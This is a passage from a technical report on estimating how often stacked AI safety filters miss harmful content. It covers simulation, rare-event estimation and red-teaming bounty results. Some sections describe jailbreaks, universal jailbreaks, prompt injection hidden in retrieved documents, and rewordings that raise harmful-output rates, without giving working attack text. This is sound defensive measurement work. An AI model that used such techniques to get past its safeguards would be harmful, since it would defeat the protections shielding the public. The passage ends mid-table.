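The highest figure at the 99th percentile is 3.6 times the lowest, and we can't tell from the expert's words which figure is right. An analyst who reports only the median would miss this difference.

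*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which applies SaferAI's method to cybercrime, avoids this ambiguity by asking experts how confident they are that the truth lies within their range. Nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and this confidence level. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. The team fitted beta distributions to the probabilities. For quantities with no natural maximum, such as the number of attackers, it used the PERT distribution, a smoother alternative to the triangular distribution.

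The experts' stated confidence may not deserve much weight. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should arguably give a wide range, but the correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the group's average had a mean of only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. In an exercise about how much AI would increase the risk, one participant apparently overlooked the starting value supplied and gave an estimate three times lower.

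The same team drew all the inputs for each simulation run from a single expert, a choice that would matter for filters too. Suppose one expert thinks that each of three layers misses 5% of harmful items and another thinks that each misses 20%. Sampling one expert per run gives a joint miss rate of either 0.0125% or 0.8%. If the simulation picked an expert separately for each layer, three-quarters of the draws would mix the two opinions and fall between those values, so the range would look narrower and understate the experts' disagreement.

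### Separating real variation from lack of knowledge

Inputs can vary for two reasons. *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (US Environmental Protection Agency, 1997) distinguishes variability, meaning real differences between people or places, from uncertainty, meaning lack of knowledge. More measurement can reduce uncertainty, but it can only describe variability better. Simon (1999) compared ways of simulating the risk at a polluted site in South Carolina where people ate contaminated fish. Differences in how much fish people eat are an example of variability.

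For filters, the most important variability is between kinds of content. Suppose that half of each team's 200 items were plain requests and half were disguised, for instance in coded language:

| | Plain | Disguised | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A misses | 1 of 100 | 11 of 100 | 12 of 200 |
| Layer B misses | 2 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 20 of 200 |
| Joint miss rate, if independent within each kind | 0.02% | 1.98% | 1.0% |

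The totals are the same as before, but the joint miss rate is 1.0% instead of 0.6%. Disguised requests are harder for both layers, so an item that gets past one is more likely to get past the other. Multiplying the two overall miss rates doesn't account for this correlation.

A two-level simulation separates variability from uncertainty by nesting one loop inside another. The outer loop draws a possible set of true miss rates, one for each layer and kind of content. The inner loop applies those rates to simulated traffic and records the joint miss rate for each kind. Repeating the outer loop gives each kind its own range. The range for disguised requests is about 1% to 4%, and a larger test could reduce this uncertainty. The hundredfold gap between the estimates for plain and disguised requests is mostly variability. A single loop that drew a kind of content at random each time would produce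 one very wide range, and a reader might conclude that the developer knew almost nothing about the stack.

Treating each kind of harmful request separately also makes it easy to recalculate the joint miss rate for a different mix without running new tests. If nine in ten harmful requests in live traffic were disguised, the joint miss rate would be about 1.8%.

Miss rates can differ greatly between kinds of attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses made-up detection rates to simulate a stack of a model that may refuse, an input classifier and an output filter. About 6% of direct prompt injections get through all three. The rate is 42% for injections hidden in documents that the model retrieves, because the input classifier doesn't check those documents. An average of the two rates would be inaccurate for both kinds of injection.

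### When both layers miss for the same reason

Splitting content into kinds captures only the shared weaknesses the analyst has thought of. Two filters may also share training data, or both may lack examples in some language. Reliability engineers account for unknown shared causes of failure by adding a term to the formula, an approach known as the beta-factor model (unrelated to the beta distribution).

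In a version for two unequal layers, a share b of the smaller miss rate comes from a common cause that defeats both layers at once. The remaining misses are independent:

c = b × min(pA, pB)

joint miss rate = c + (pA − c) × (pB − c)

With pA at 6%, pB at 10% and b at 0.25, c is 1.5%. The rest of the formula is 4.5% × 8.5%, or 0.4%, so the joint miss rate is 1.9%. (Strictly, the second term should be divided by 1 − c, but the difference here is negligible.)

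| b | Joint miss rate | Layer B's miss rate on items that A missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 54% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 100% |

The original simulation gave a 95% range of 0.3% to 1.2%. A b of 0.25 is enough to put the true rate well outside that range. Testing each layer on 2,000 items instead of 200, with the same miss rates, would narrow the range to between 0.48% and 0.75%. The narrower range would still apply only to independent layers, because the larger tests wouldn't measure b. The only firm limit is that the joint miss rate can't exceed layer A's 6%, since every missed item has to get past layer A.

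The last column suggests that it is better to ask experts or testers what share of the items that A misses would also get past B. Many people could estimate this share, but few have an intuition about b. Multiplying the share by pA gives the joint miss rate without assuming independence. Murray and colleagues used this kind of question when they asked experts how likely each step of a cyberattack was to succeed, given that the previous one had. If the two teams in the example had run both layers on the same 200 items, they could have counted the shared misses. A later section covers the results of such counts.

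### Finding the input that matters

An analyst who doesn't know b can treat it as one more uncertain input. If every value from 0 to 0.5 is equally likely, the simulation gives a median joint miss rate of about 1.9% and a 95% range from about 0.6% to 4%.

Sensitivity analysis then shows how much each input contributes to that range. The simplest method is to fix one input at its central value, rerun the simulation and see how much the range shrinks. A more thorough method divides the variance of the output among the inputs. In this example, uncertainty about b accounts for about two-thirds of the variance. Most of the rest comes from layer A's miss rate and very little from layer B's, because a common cause can account for no more misses than the better layer has. The teams should therefore spend their next test budget on running both layers on the same items, since testing layer B alone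 on another 1,000 items would barely narrow the range.

This conclusion depends on the range chosen for b, which is a guess. If b had ranged only from 0 to 0.1, about three-quarters of the variance would have come from sampling error in the two miss rates. EPA requires a risk assessment to justify its input distributions, report its sensitivity analyses, and discuss any moderate or strong correlation between inputs. It also asks whether the upper percentiles are numerically stable. With 10,000 draws, only 100 lie above the 99th percentile, so a second run can give a noticeably different figure. More draws solve that problem. Importance sampling, which the next section explains, can also solve it by drawing rare cases more often.

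### A biosecurity study that simulated its judge's errors

Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, used Monte Carlo simulation to find out whether an imperfect judge had distorted their results. They gave 32 language models 631 prompts that asked for toxin-like proteins. A count of refusals couldn't tell them whether the answers were dangerous, since a model that complies may produce biological gibberish. They therefore defined the functional harmfulness rate, which is the share of prompts for which three things are all true:

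- The model complies instead of refusing.
- The answer contains a protein sequence that prediction software rates as biologically plausible.
- A separate classifier predicts that the protein is toxic.

The rate ranged from 0% for several models to 50.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. It is a screening measure, and nobody made or tested the proteins.

A small language model judged whether each response was a refusal. On 200 responses that people had also labelled, the judge mistook 13 of 106 compliant answers for refusals and 7 of 94 refusals for compliance. Errors at that rate across roughly 20,000 responses could have changed the results, so the team ran 10,000 trials. In each trial, they randomly changed the judge's labels according to those error rates and recalculated the functional harmfulness rate for every model. The largest shift was 1.5 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash's 95% range was 49.2%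 to 51.9%, and the models with the highest rates stayed at the top in every trial.

The simulation held the judge's error rates fixed at the values from the 200 labelled responses. But with 13 errors in 106, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 20%. Drawing the error rates from beta distributions in an outer loop would have included this uncertainty.

One of the published ranges is also hard to explain. Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 6.3% with a range up to 7.5%, but the judge labelled only 0.2% of that model's responses as refusals, so correcting the judge could raise the rate by at most 0.2 points. The 1.5-point figure is therefore better taken as a sign that the judge's errors were a minor problem than as a precise margin.

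Other inputs probably mattered more than the judge's errors. With 631 prompts, chance alone gives Gemini 3 Flash a 95% interval of about 47% to 55%, much wider than the range from those errors. The choice of toxicity classifier also matters, since the one Quan and colleagues used recognised 93.2% of known toxins and an alternative recognised only 33.6%. They report that stricter classifiers lower the functional harmfulness rate but barely change the ranking of the models, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

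### Risk models of AI misuse

Several research groups have published simulations of how people might misuse AI, but their estimates of safeguards' effects are weaker than their estimates of attackers and damage. Murray and colleagues built nine models of cybercrime, with ranges for the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. They assumed that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, either by getting around the safeguards or by using a model they can modify, so a stack's miss rate doesn't appear in the calculation. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

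Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, represent safeguards with a single multiplier that compares the harm expected under restricted access with the harm expected if anyone can use the model through a public interface. They chose the multiplier's values themselves, and they describe the evidence on how well access restrictions work as the weakest in their model. They also ignore correlation between the stages of an attack.

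Their calculation is more useful for working backward from a limit on harm to the safeguards needed to meet it. To keep the added harm from cyberattacks below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Anterola and colleagues treat this figure as a target for auditors to check, using measurements such as how often attackers get past monitoring. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too limited to support any number.

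*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to simulating a stack. Its model combines a survey of experts with red-teaming results. The experts estimate how many people attempt a large-scale attack each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success would do. The red team measures how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards, including the time lost to account bans.

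The model adds that time to the attacker's schedule. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so the work takes 20 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 80 as they would otherwise have had on day 20. Many attackers will have given up by then. The model's output is expected harm per year, which depends on how much time the safeguards add and not directly on a miss rate.

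Clymer and colleagues then simulated a deployment many times. In each run, attackers start at random moments, and at some point someone releases a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, so a developer who could respond within one month would have time to act. The simulation randomizes the timing of the attacks but uses one set of example values for the other inputs, so the three-month estimate has no range. Clymer and colleagues call it "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and argue that such a model is generally more helpful than none.

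### Does simulation add anything?

The main objection to simulation is that running more draws adds no observations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, for example, assumes that a direct prompt injection gets past the model 40% of the time, the input classifier 30% of the time and the output filter 50% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 6%. The simulation, with 2,000 requests of each type, matches the results of such multiplications to within 1.5 percentage points. A larger run would come closer to the number that the formula already gives exactly, but the three rates would still be assumptions.

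The simulation's output can also look more certain than it is. *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's original paper on its filters, simulated an attacker who needs help with a 50-step scientific process. Without filters, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With them, each step has a 60% chance of being unaffected and a 40% chance of dropping to 50% success. In the median result, the filters made success about 100,000 times less likely. That figure holds only if the filters affect each step independently. If a jailbreak instead worked for either every step or none, the filters would make no difference 60% of the time, so the median reduction would be zero. The paper describes the model as illustrative and warns that its error bars understate the uncertainty because they leave out errors in the model itself.

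Physical engineering has the same problem. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) recounts that the flow was well above the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis.

Defenders of simulation reply that developers make such guesses anyway. A developer who claims that three good layers make a stack safe is assuming something about each layer's miss rate and about the dependence between layers. Simulating the stack requires writing those assumptions down, and a sensitivity analysis shows which of them the conclusion depends on. In *Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments*, an EPA regional office advises against relying on the method alone, or even mainly, but considers it clearly better than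 describing uncertainty in words.

The reply is convincing for any guess that appears in the formula, but a sensitivity analysis can't vary an input that the analyst left out. In the two-layer example, an analyst who starts from pA × pB will find that layer A's miss rate contributes most to the spread and recommend testing layer A on more items. Only an analyst who includes b in the formula will discover that the layers need to be tested together.

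## Extrapolating to failures too rare to observe

Neither counting nor simulation works well at very low failure rates, because counting requires too many harmful items and simulation depends on a guess about how often layers fail together. Deployment also involves far more prompts than any test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model whose refusals break down on about one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss the problem, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred that trigger it.

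Some researchers argue that an ordinary test can still provide information about failures too rare to appear in it, because an item that passes can come close to failing. They use these near misses to estimate the shape of the distribution's tail, the far end where the rare cases lie. Hydrologists do much the same when they estimate the hundred-year flood from thirty years of river levels.

### Near misses in ordinary tests

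A model's response to the same query varies from run to run, so each query has some chance of producing a harmful response. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. A tester who samples one response and sees a refusal learns little about this probability, because a refusal is the likely result whether it is 1 in 50 or 1 in 50 million.

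In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one response per request. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any jailbreak. They first generated one response per request by choosing the most likely word at each step, then sampled 10,000 responses per request. Another language model judged which responses were harmful.

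| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples, the judge's mistakes could explain the whole pattern. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests. This explanation is unlikely for Olmo, because the judge flagged nothing in more than 2.5 million responses to the other 82% of requests. But an estimated probability below the judge's false-alarm rate still means little.

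### A straight line through the highest scores

Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a large deployment. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

A p of 0.0001 becomes −2.22, a p of 0.001 becomes −1.93, and a p of 0.5 becomes 0.37. Higher probabilities get higher scores, and every score, including a forecast, converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

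Let S be the share of queries that score above a given value. The method assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of S falls in a straight line as the score rises:

log S = a × score + b

Here a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. If a statistician takes the highest of many independent draws, and does this over and over, the distribution of those maxima tends towards one of three shapes under fairly general conditions. One of the three is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding a value x is

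1 − exp(−t), where t = e^(−(x − μ)/β)

The constants μ and β set the location and the spread. When x is large, t is tiny, and 1 − exp(−t) is almost exactly t. The logarithm of t is −x/β + μ/β, a straight line in x. Jones and colleagues show that if the maxima follow a Gumbel distribution, the highest scores of individual queries follow the same line.

The theory doesn't determine which of the three shapes applies to language models. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with scaling laws, which describe the regular fall in a model's prediction error as the computing power used to train it increases. Accurate forecasts would be a stronger argument for the choice.

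To make a forecast, let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. The share of queries above Q is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Since log(1/n) is −log n, rearranging gives

Q = −(log n + b) / a

Jones and colleagues mistakenly print a minus sign in front of b in their formula. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct version.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 queries, of which the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001 and the top 0.1% have one of at least 0.001. The line through those two points has a = −8.00 and b = −22.38. For the worst of 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so Q is −(11.51 − 22.38) / (−8.00), or −1.36. That converts back to a probability of about 2%.

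| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% | forecast |

Someone who simply continued the tenfold growth between the first two rows would have forecast 10%. With the misprinted sign, the formula gives 99%.

The same line yields two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. In the example, the line reaches 50% at about one query in 100 billion, although nobody should trust a line based on 1,000 queries that far out. The other is the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries produces a harmful response when the model answers each of them once:

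aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The line implies that the 1,000 riskiest of the 100,000 queries would together produce about 0.5 harmful responses on average, which gives roughly a 40% chance of at least one. The worst single query has only a 2% chance, so a developer who looked only at that query would seriously underestimate the risk.

### How accurate the forecasts were

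Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each question. The team treated 100 to 1,000 of these as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others as the deployment, then compared the forecast with the results on the deployment queries. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. In most experiments, the team measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or of a keyword within it, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities without sampling.

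The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical queries instead of the highest-scoring ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of 10.

| Forecast | Extreme value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
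| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The typical error for the worst query is a factor of about 50 with the extreme value method and 250 with the baseline. The extreme value method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time and the baseline 72% of the time, whereas an unbiased method would do so half the time. Overestimates are safer, since an underestimate may lead a developer to release something dangerous.

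The forecasts varied widely in accuracy around this average. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer with a single forecast cannot tell which group it belongs to.

Part of the problem is that the method fits its line to only ten scores. A slope estimated from ten points can easily be off by a third, which in the worked example would put the forecast anywhere from about 1% to 4%. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the method's average error by about 0.7 powers of ten, compared with a reduction of 0.1 for the baseline.

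A smaller experiment measured something closer to what a developer wants to know. The team sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of the harmful information. The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 when assuming that deployment would contain nothing worse than the test did. This was an easier problem, however, because the deployments had at most 10,000 queries and the probabilities were large enough to measure by sampling.

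All these test and deployment queries came from the same generator. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on prompts from real users, using WildChat conversations labeled for toxicity. They measured risk as the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times the size of the test set.

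The forecast error can be divided into three parts. The first is noise from the few highest scores in the test, which usually makes the forecast too high. That fits the 34% that Jones and colleagues found. The second is curvature in the tail of the distribution. If the tail bends towards higher scores, the forecast will be too low. The third comes from a kind of query that occurs in deployment but is too rare to appear in the test. Such queries always push the forecast down, and a developer can't see this effect in the test data. A later section discusses this problem.

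Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tuned models so that the line predicted the worst cases better, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. On the toxic prompts, the median improvement for one small model was a factor of 3.3. A filter's developer could perhaps do the same, but this would produce a more predictable filter without revealing the miss rate of the existing one.

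### Sampling from a model that fails more often

The second method, importance sampling, estimates the probability of a rare failure directly instead of extending a line. It dates from the 1950s, and engineers and physicists use it for events too rare to study with ordinary simulations. The analyst samples from an altered system in which the event is common, then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

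Wu and Hilton (2024) applied the method to language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They asked how often a random input would make a model produce one particular token (a word or part of a word). They pointed out that when an event's probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n almost always contains no cases, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Their model always chose its most likely output, so only the input varied. Later studies mostly fix the input and let the output vary, as a chatbot's does.

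The analyst draws N responses from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. For each response x, p(x) is the probability that the original model would write it, and q(x) is the probability that the altered copy would. The judge's verdict h(x) is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The estimate is the average of the weighted verdicts:

estimate = (1/N) × the sum of [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

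Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times and the altered copy does so once in 10. If every harmful response is 1,000 times likelier under the altered copy, each one gets a weight of 1/1,000. Out of 500 samples from the altered copy, about 50 are harmful, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.0001. 500 samples from the original model would most likely have included no harmful responses.

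In practice, the weights differ between responses, sometimes enormously. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words, so small differences multiply. If the original model gives each word a probability 10% higher than the altered copy does, a 100-word response gets a weight of about 14,000.

The worst case is a kind of failure that the altered model rarely produces. Suppose that half of the original model's harmful responses are blunt and half are disguised as fiction, and that each kind has a probability of 0.00005 per sample. The altered model often produces blunt ones but produces a disguised one only once in a million samples, so each disguised response gets a weight of 50. In 1,999 out of 2,000 runs of 500 samples, no disguised response appears, and the estimate is about half the true value. In the remaining run, a single disguised response adds 50/500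 to the estimate, raising it to about 10%, a thousand times too high. The estimator is still right on average, but someone who runs it once will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low.

Angell and colleagues limit the problem by mixing the original model into the altered one, so that any output the original could produce remains possible, and by choosing the mixture that should make the weights vary least. On the StrongREJECT requests, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, they could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

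The comparison can't confirm rates much lower than 1 in 10,000. Observing one harmful response in 10,000 samples is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, and the team left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful responses. Some of their estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion, and they didn't test whether those are right.

For people who test filters, the most useful finding may be that rewording a request often changes the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another language model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without changing the meaning or trying to get around safeguards. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of harm was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

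Picking the worst of 25 estimates also tends to select for estimation error, so the team checked the results by ordinary sampling, drawing 100 responses for each of 100 requests. With the original wording, 11% of requests produced a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 61% for the worst rewording. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%. A precise probability for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from the same request worded differently.

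Combining many such estimates works better. If F is the share of test queries with a probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the reworded queries and predicted the other 70% well. But they describe a random split of all 7,725 wordings, which would put versions of nearly every request in both parts. If so, the test shows that the method can predict new wordings of familiar requests, and new requests would be harder to predict.

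### Down to one in a billion

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, studied much rarer events by choosing ones whose true probability they could calculate. Most of their 319 events were simple, such as a particular rare word appearing somewhere in a short text. At each step of writing, a language model assigns a probability to every word it knows. Adding up the rare word's probability at each step until it appears, and averaging these sums over many texts, gives its true rate with little error, even if the word never appears. This method doesn't work for harmful outputs, because a model doesn't assign a probability to harmfulness.

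The team trained the altered model to make the event more likely while penalising it for drifting too far from the original. They tested the method on 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, it needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of runs, compared with about 92 million for ordinary sampling. Including training, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient for events this rare. The rarest events in the study had a probability of about one in a billion.

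The gains shrank when the event became more complicated. The method was at best 35 times as efficient as ordinary sampling when three given words had to appear in order, and at best 11 times as efficient when they could appear in any order. This is partly because these events were less rare, but an event that can happen in several ways is also harder to cover, and harmfulness is more complicated than any combination of three words.

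Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths." Steady weights are reassuring only about the kinds of failure already observed. They also tested a competing method, which explores by repeatedly rewriting the end of a text, and gave it a larger computing budget. It found no cases of three events with probabilities below 1 in 100,000, so it estimated their probabilities as zero. A tester who didn't know the true rates could easily have found that estimate reassuring.

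### From a model's answers to a stack's misses

All these studies estimated what a model would write. None of them measured a deployed stack of filters, but the event is easy to redefine. A response would count only if it is harmful and every layer lets it through, so the verdict h(x) in the importance-sampling formula becomes

h(x) = harmful(x) × passes layer 1 × … × passes layer k

where each factor is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For a model with output filters, this gives the probability that one try at a query yields a harmful response that reaches the user. As with a count of joint misses, there is no need to assume that the layers fail independently. To turn an average over all traffic into a joint miss rate, the tester would also have to divide by the share of traffic that is harmful.

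It is harder to find an altered model that produces the kinds of harmful answers the filters miss. A copy that simply refuses less will mostly write openly harmful answers, which output filters catch. The answers that get through may be coded, fragmentary or in an unusual language. If the altered copy rarely writes those, the estimate will usually be too low, as in the example of responses disguised as fiction.

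Extreme value forecasts have a different problem. An input classifier gives the same prompt the same score every time, so a prompt that it blocks has an elicitation probability of exactly zero, however close its score was to the threshold. To capture these near misses, the tester has to record the classifier's score as well as whether it blocked the prompt.

Those scores allow a third method, multilevel splitting, which also dates from the 1950s and breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) describes it using a quantity X and a series of rising levels. The chance that X exceeds the highest level is the chance that it exceeds the first, times the chance that it exceeds the second given that it exceeded the first, and so on.

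For a filter, the levels could be steps towards the blocking threshold. An item's margin is its score minus the threshold, so the filter lets the item through when the margin is below zero. In a stack where any layer can block, an item has to get past every layer, so its overall margin is the largest of its margins across the layers. The overall margin is the smallest one in a cascade, where one clearance is enough. To compute this, the tester would have to run the second stage on every item, even those the first stage would normally clear.

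The procedure might go as follows:

1. Score 1,000 harmful items and find the margin that the lowest tenth fall below, say 0.4.
2. Keep those 100 items and create variations of them until there are again 1,000, all with margins below 0.4.
3. Find the margin that the lowest tenth of these fall below, and repeat.
4. Stop when a tenth of the items have margins below zero, which means that the stack lets them through.

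If this takes four rounds, the joint miss rate is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. A direct test of 4,000 items would have a 67% chance of finding no misses. In the ideal case, where the variations are as good as fresh items, the standard error would be about 19% of the estimate. Getting the same precision by counting misses would take about 280,000 harmful items.

Unlike importance sampling, splitting doesn't require an altered model, which *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) counts as the main advantage of such methods. It does require a way to create variations that are distributed like real harmful items at that level. For a model's responses, the tester can have the model rewrite the end of a response and keep the new version only if its margin is still low enough. Prompts have no such generator because real users write them, and a language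 model that imitates users would produce its own mix of prompts.

The levels also have to lead the search to the misses. If the filter gives a harmful prompt in a neglected language a score near zero, moving through English prompts with progressively lower scores will not reach it. The tester would then get an estimate that looks reliable but covers only the English prompts.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested splitting on very small language models, for single words with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They worked with the models' internal activations because searching through text for the rarest words often found nothing and gave an estimate of zero. Splitting usually beat the best earlier method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more,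 the earlier method could do better because its estimates tended to be too high. A safety team might reasonably prefer the earlier method for that reason.

In the test by Yang and colleagues that most resembled a filter, the rare event was a text that a profanity classifier scored above 0.999. GPT-2 Small produced such texts about once in 12,000 tries. After training, the method needed 64 samples to estimate that rate within a factor of ten in 95% of runs, compared with about 35,000 for ordinary sampling. But by the study's figures, training took about 213 seconds of computing time and the 35,000 ordinary samples would take about 160, so ordinary sampling still took less computing time at that level of rarity. The test also counted high-scoring texts, which a filter would block, whereas a miss is a harmful text with a low score. Recognising a miss takes a second judge that doesn't share the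 filter's blind spots.

Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside tester usually doesn't. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies rare-event estimation to ten open models and two frontier ones, but the failure it measures is excessive use of computing resources, not harmful content. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that importance sampling and splitting both work by deliberately causing many failures, which may itself be dangerous if the failures are severe.

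A developer with full access still has to assume that future queries will resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small beta release, which seems reasonable for ordinary users. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. An attacker who rewords a refused request and tries again isn't sampling at random from the test distribution. Phi-4's failure rate went from one in a million to 19% within 25 rewordings that weren't meant as attacks.

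## Measuring how much effort it takes to find a miss

People who want a harmful answer look for an approach that works and then reuse it, so many red-teamers consider an average miss rate a poor guide to how well a stack holds up against attackers. They prefer to measure how often testers find a serious gap and how much work it takes.

Suppose two filters each miss 100 of 10,000 harmful requests, a miss rate of 1%. The first filter's misses have nothing in common, so an attacker who needs answers to 50 questions has to find a new gap for each one. That takes about 5,000 requests, of which the filter blocks about 4,950, and the developer would probably ban the account long before the attacker finished. The second filter's misses all share one approach, which works for almost any question. An attacker who knows that approach needs only about 50 requests.

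A universal jailbreak is an approach that works on most of the harmful requests in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's first paper on its filters, concentrates on them because someone without scientific training needs help with most steps of a process, specific detail at each step, and reliable answers, since they can't check the answers themselves. Narrower jailbreaks can also have large consequences. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, one alleged jailbreak, limited to cybersecurity, led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

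### Anthropic's first bounty programme

The January 2025 paper describes a programme in which Anthropic invited 405 people to break a prototype, a Claude model with an input classifier and an output classifier. About 183 of them were active, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report. Participants had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as much as the answer from a model without safeguards.

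The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six of them. The prototype would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have deployed it.

Anthropic then took a random tenth of the participants' prompts and measured how often they succeeded against different configurations:

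| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | 16% |
| Model with safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

Even the model without safety training gave a qualifying answer only 16% of the time, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the filters. Comparing the 0.5% with the 14% is therefore fairer, and it implies that the two classifiers stopped about 96% of the attacks that would have succeeded against the safety-trained model.

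These rates are averages over individual prompts, most of which a tester would abandon, so they don't measure the chance that a persistent tester ends up with something reusable. They also depend heavily on the choice of questions, since the hardest question had four successful reports and the easiest had more than 30. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grading and probably contained less useful information than their scores suggest.

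One report initially seemed to contain answers to all ten questions, but a software error had let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier flagged the response. A test of the classifier's verdicts alone would have counted those responses as caught. People who attack the whole system can find this kind of miss, which is an advantage of red-teaming over a labelled test set.

### Four systems and 21 vulnerabilities

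A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published results for four systems, this time using eight questions. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The intervals below are calculated from their counts.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
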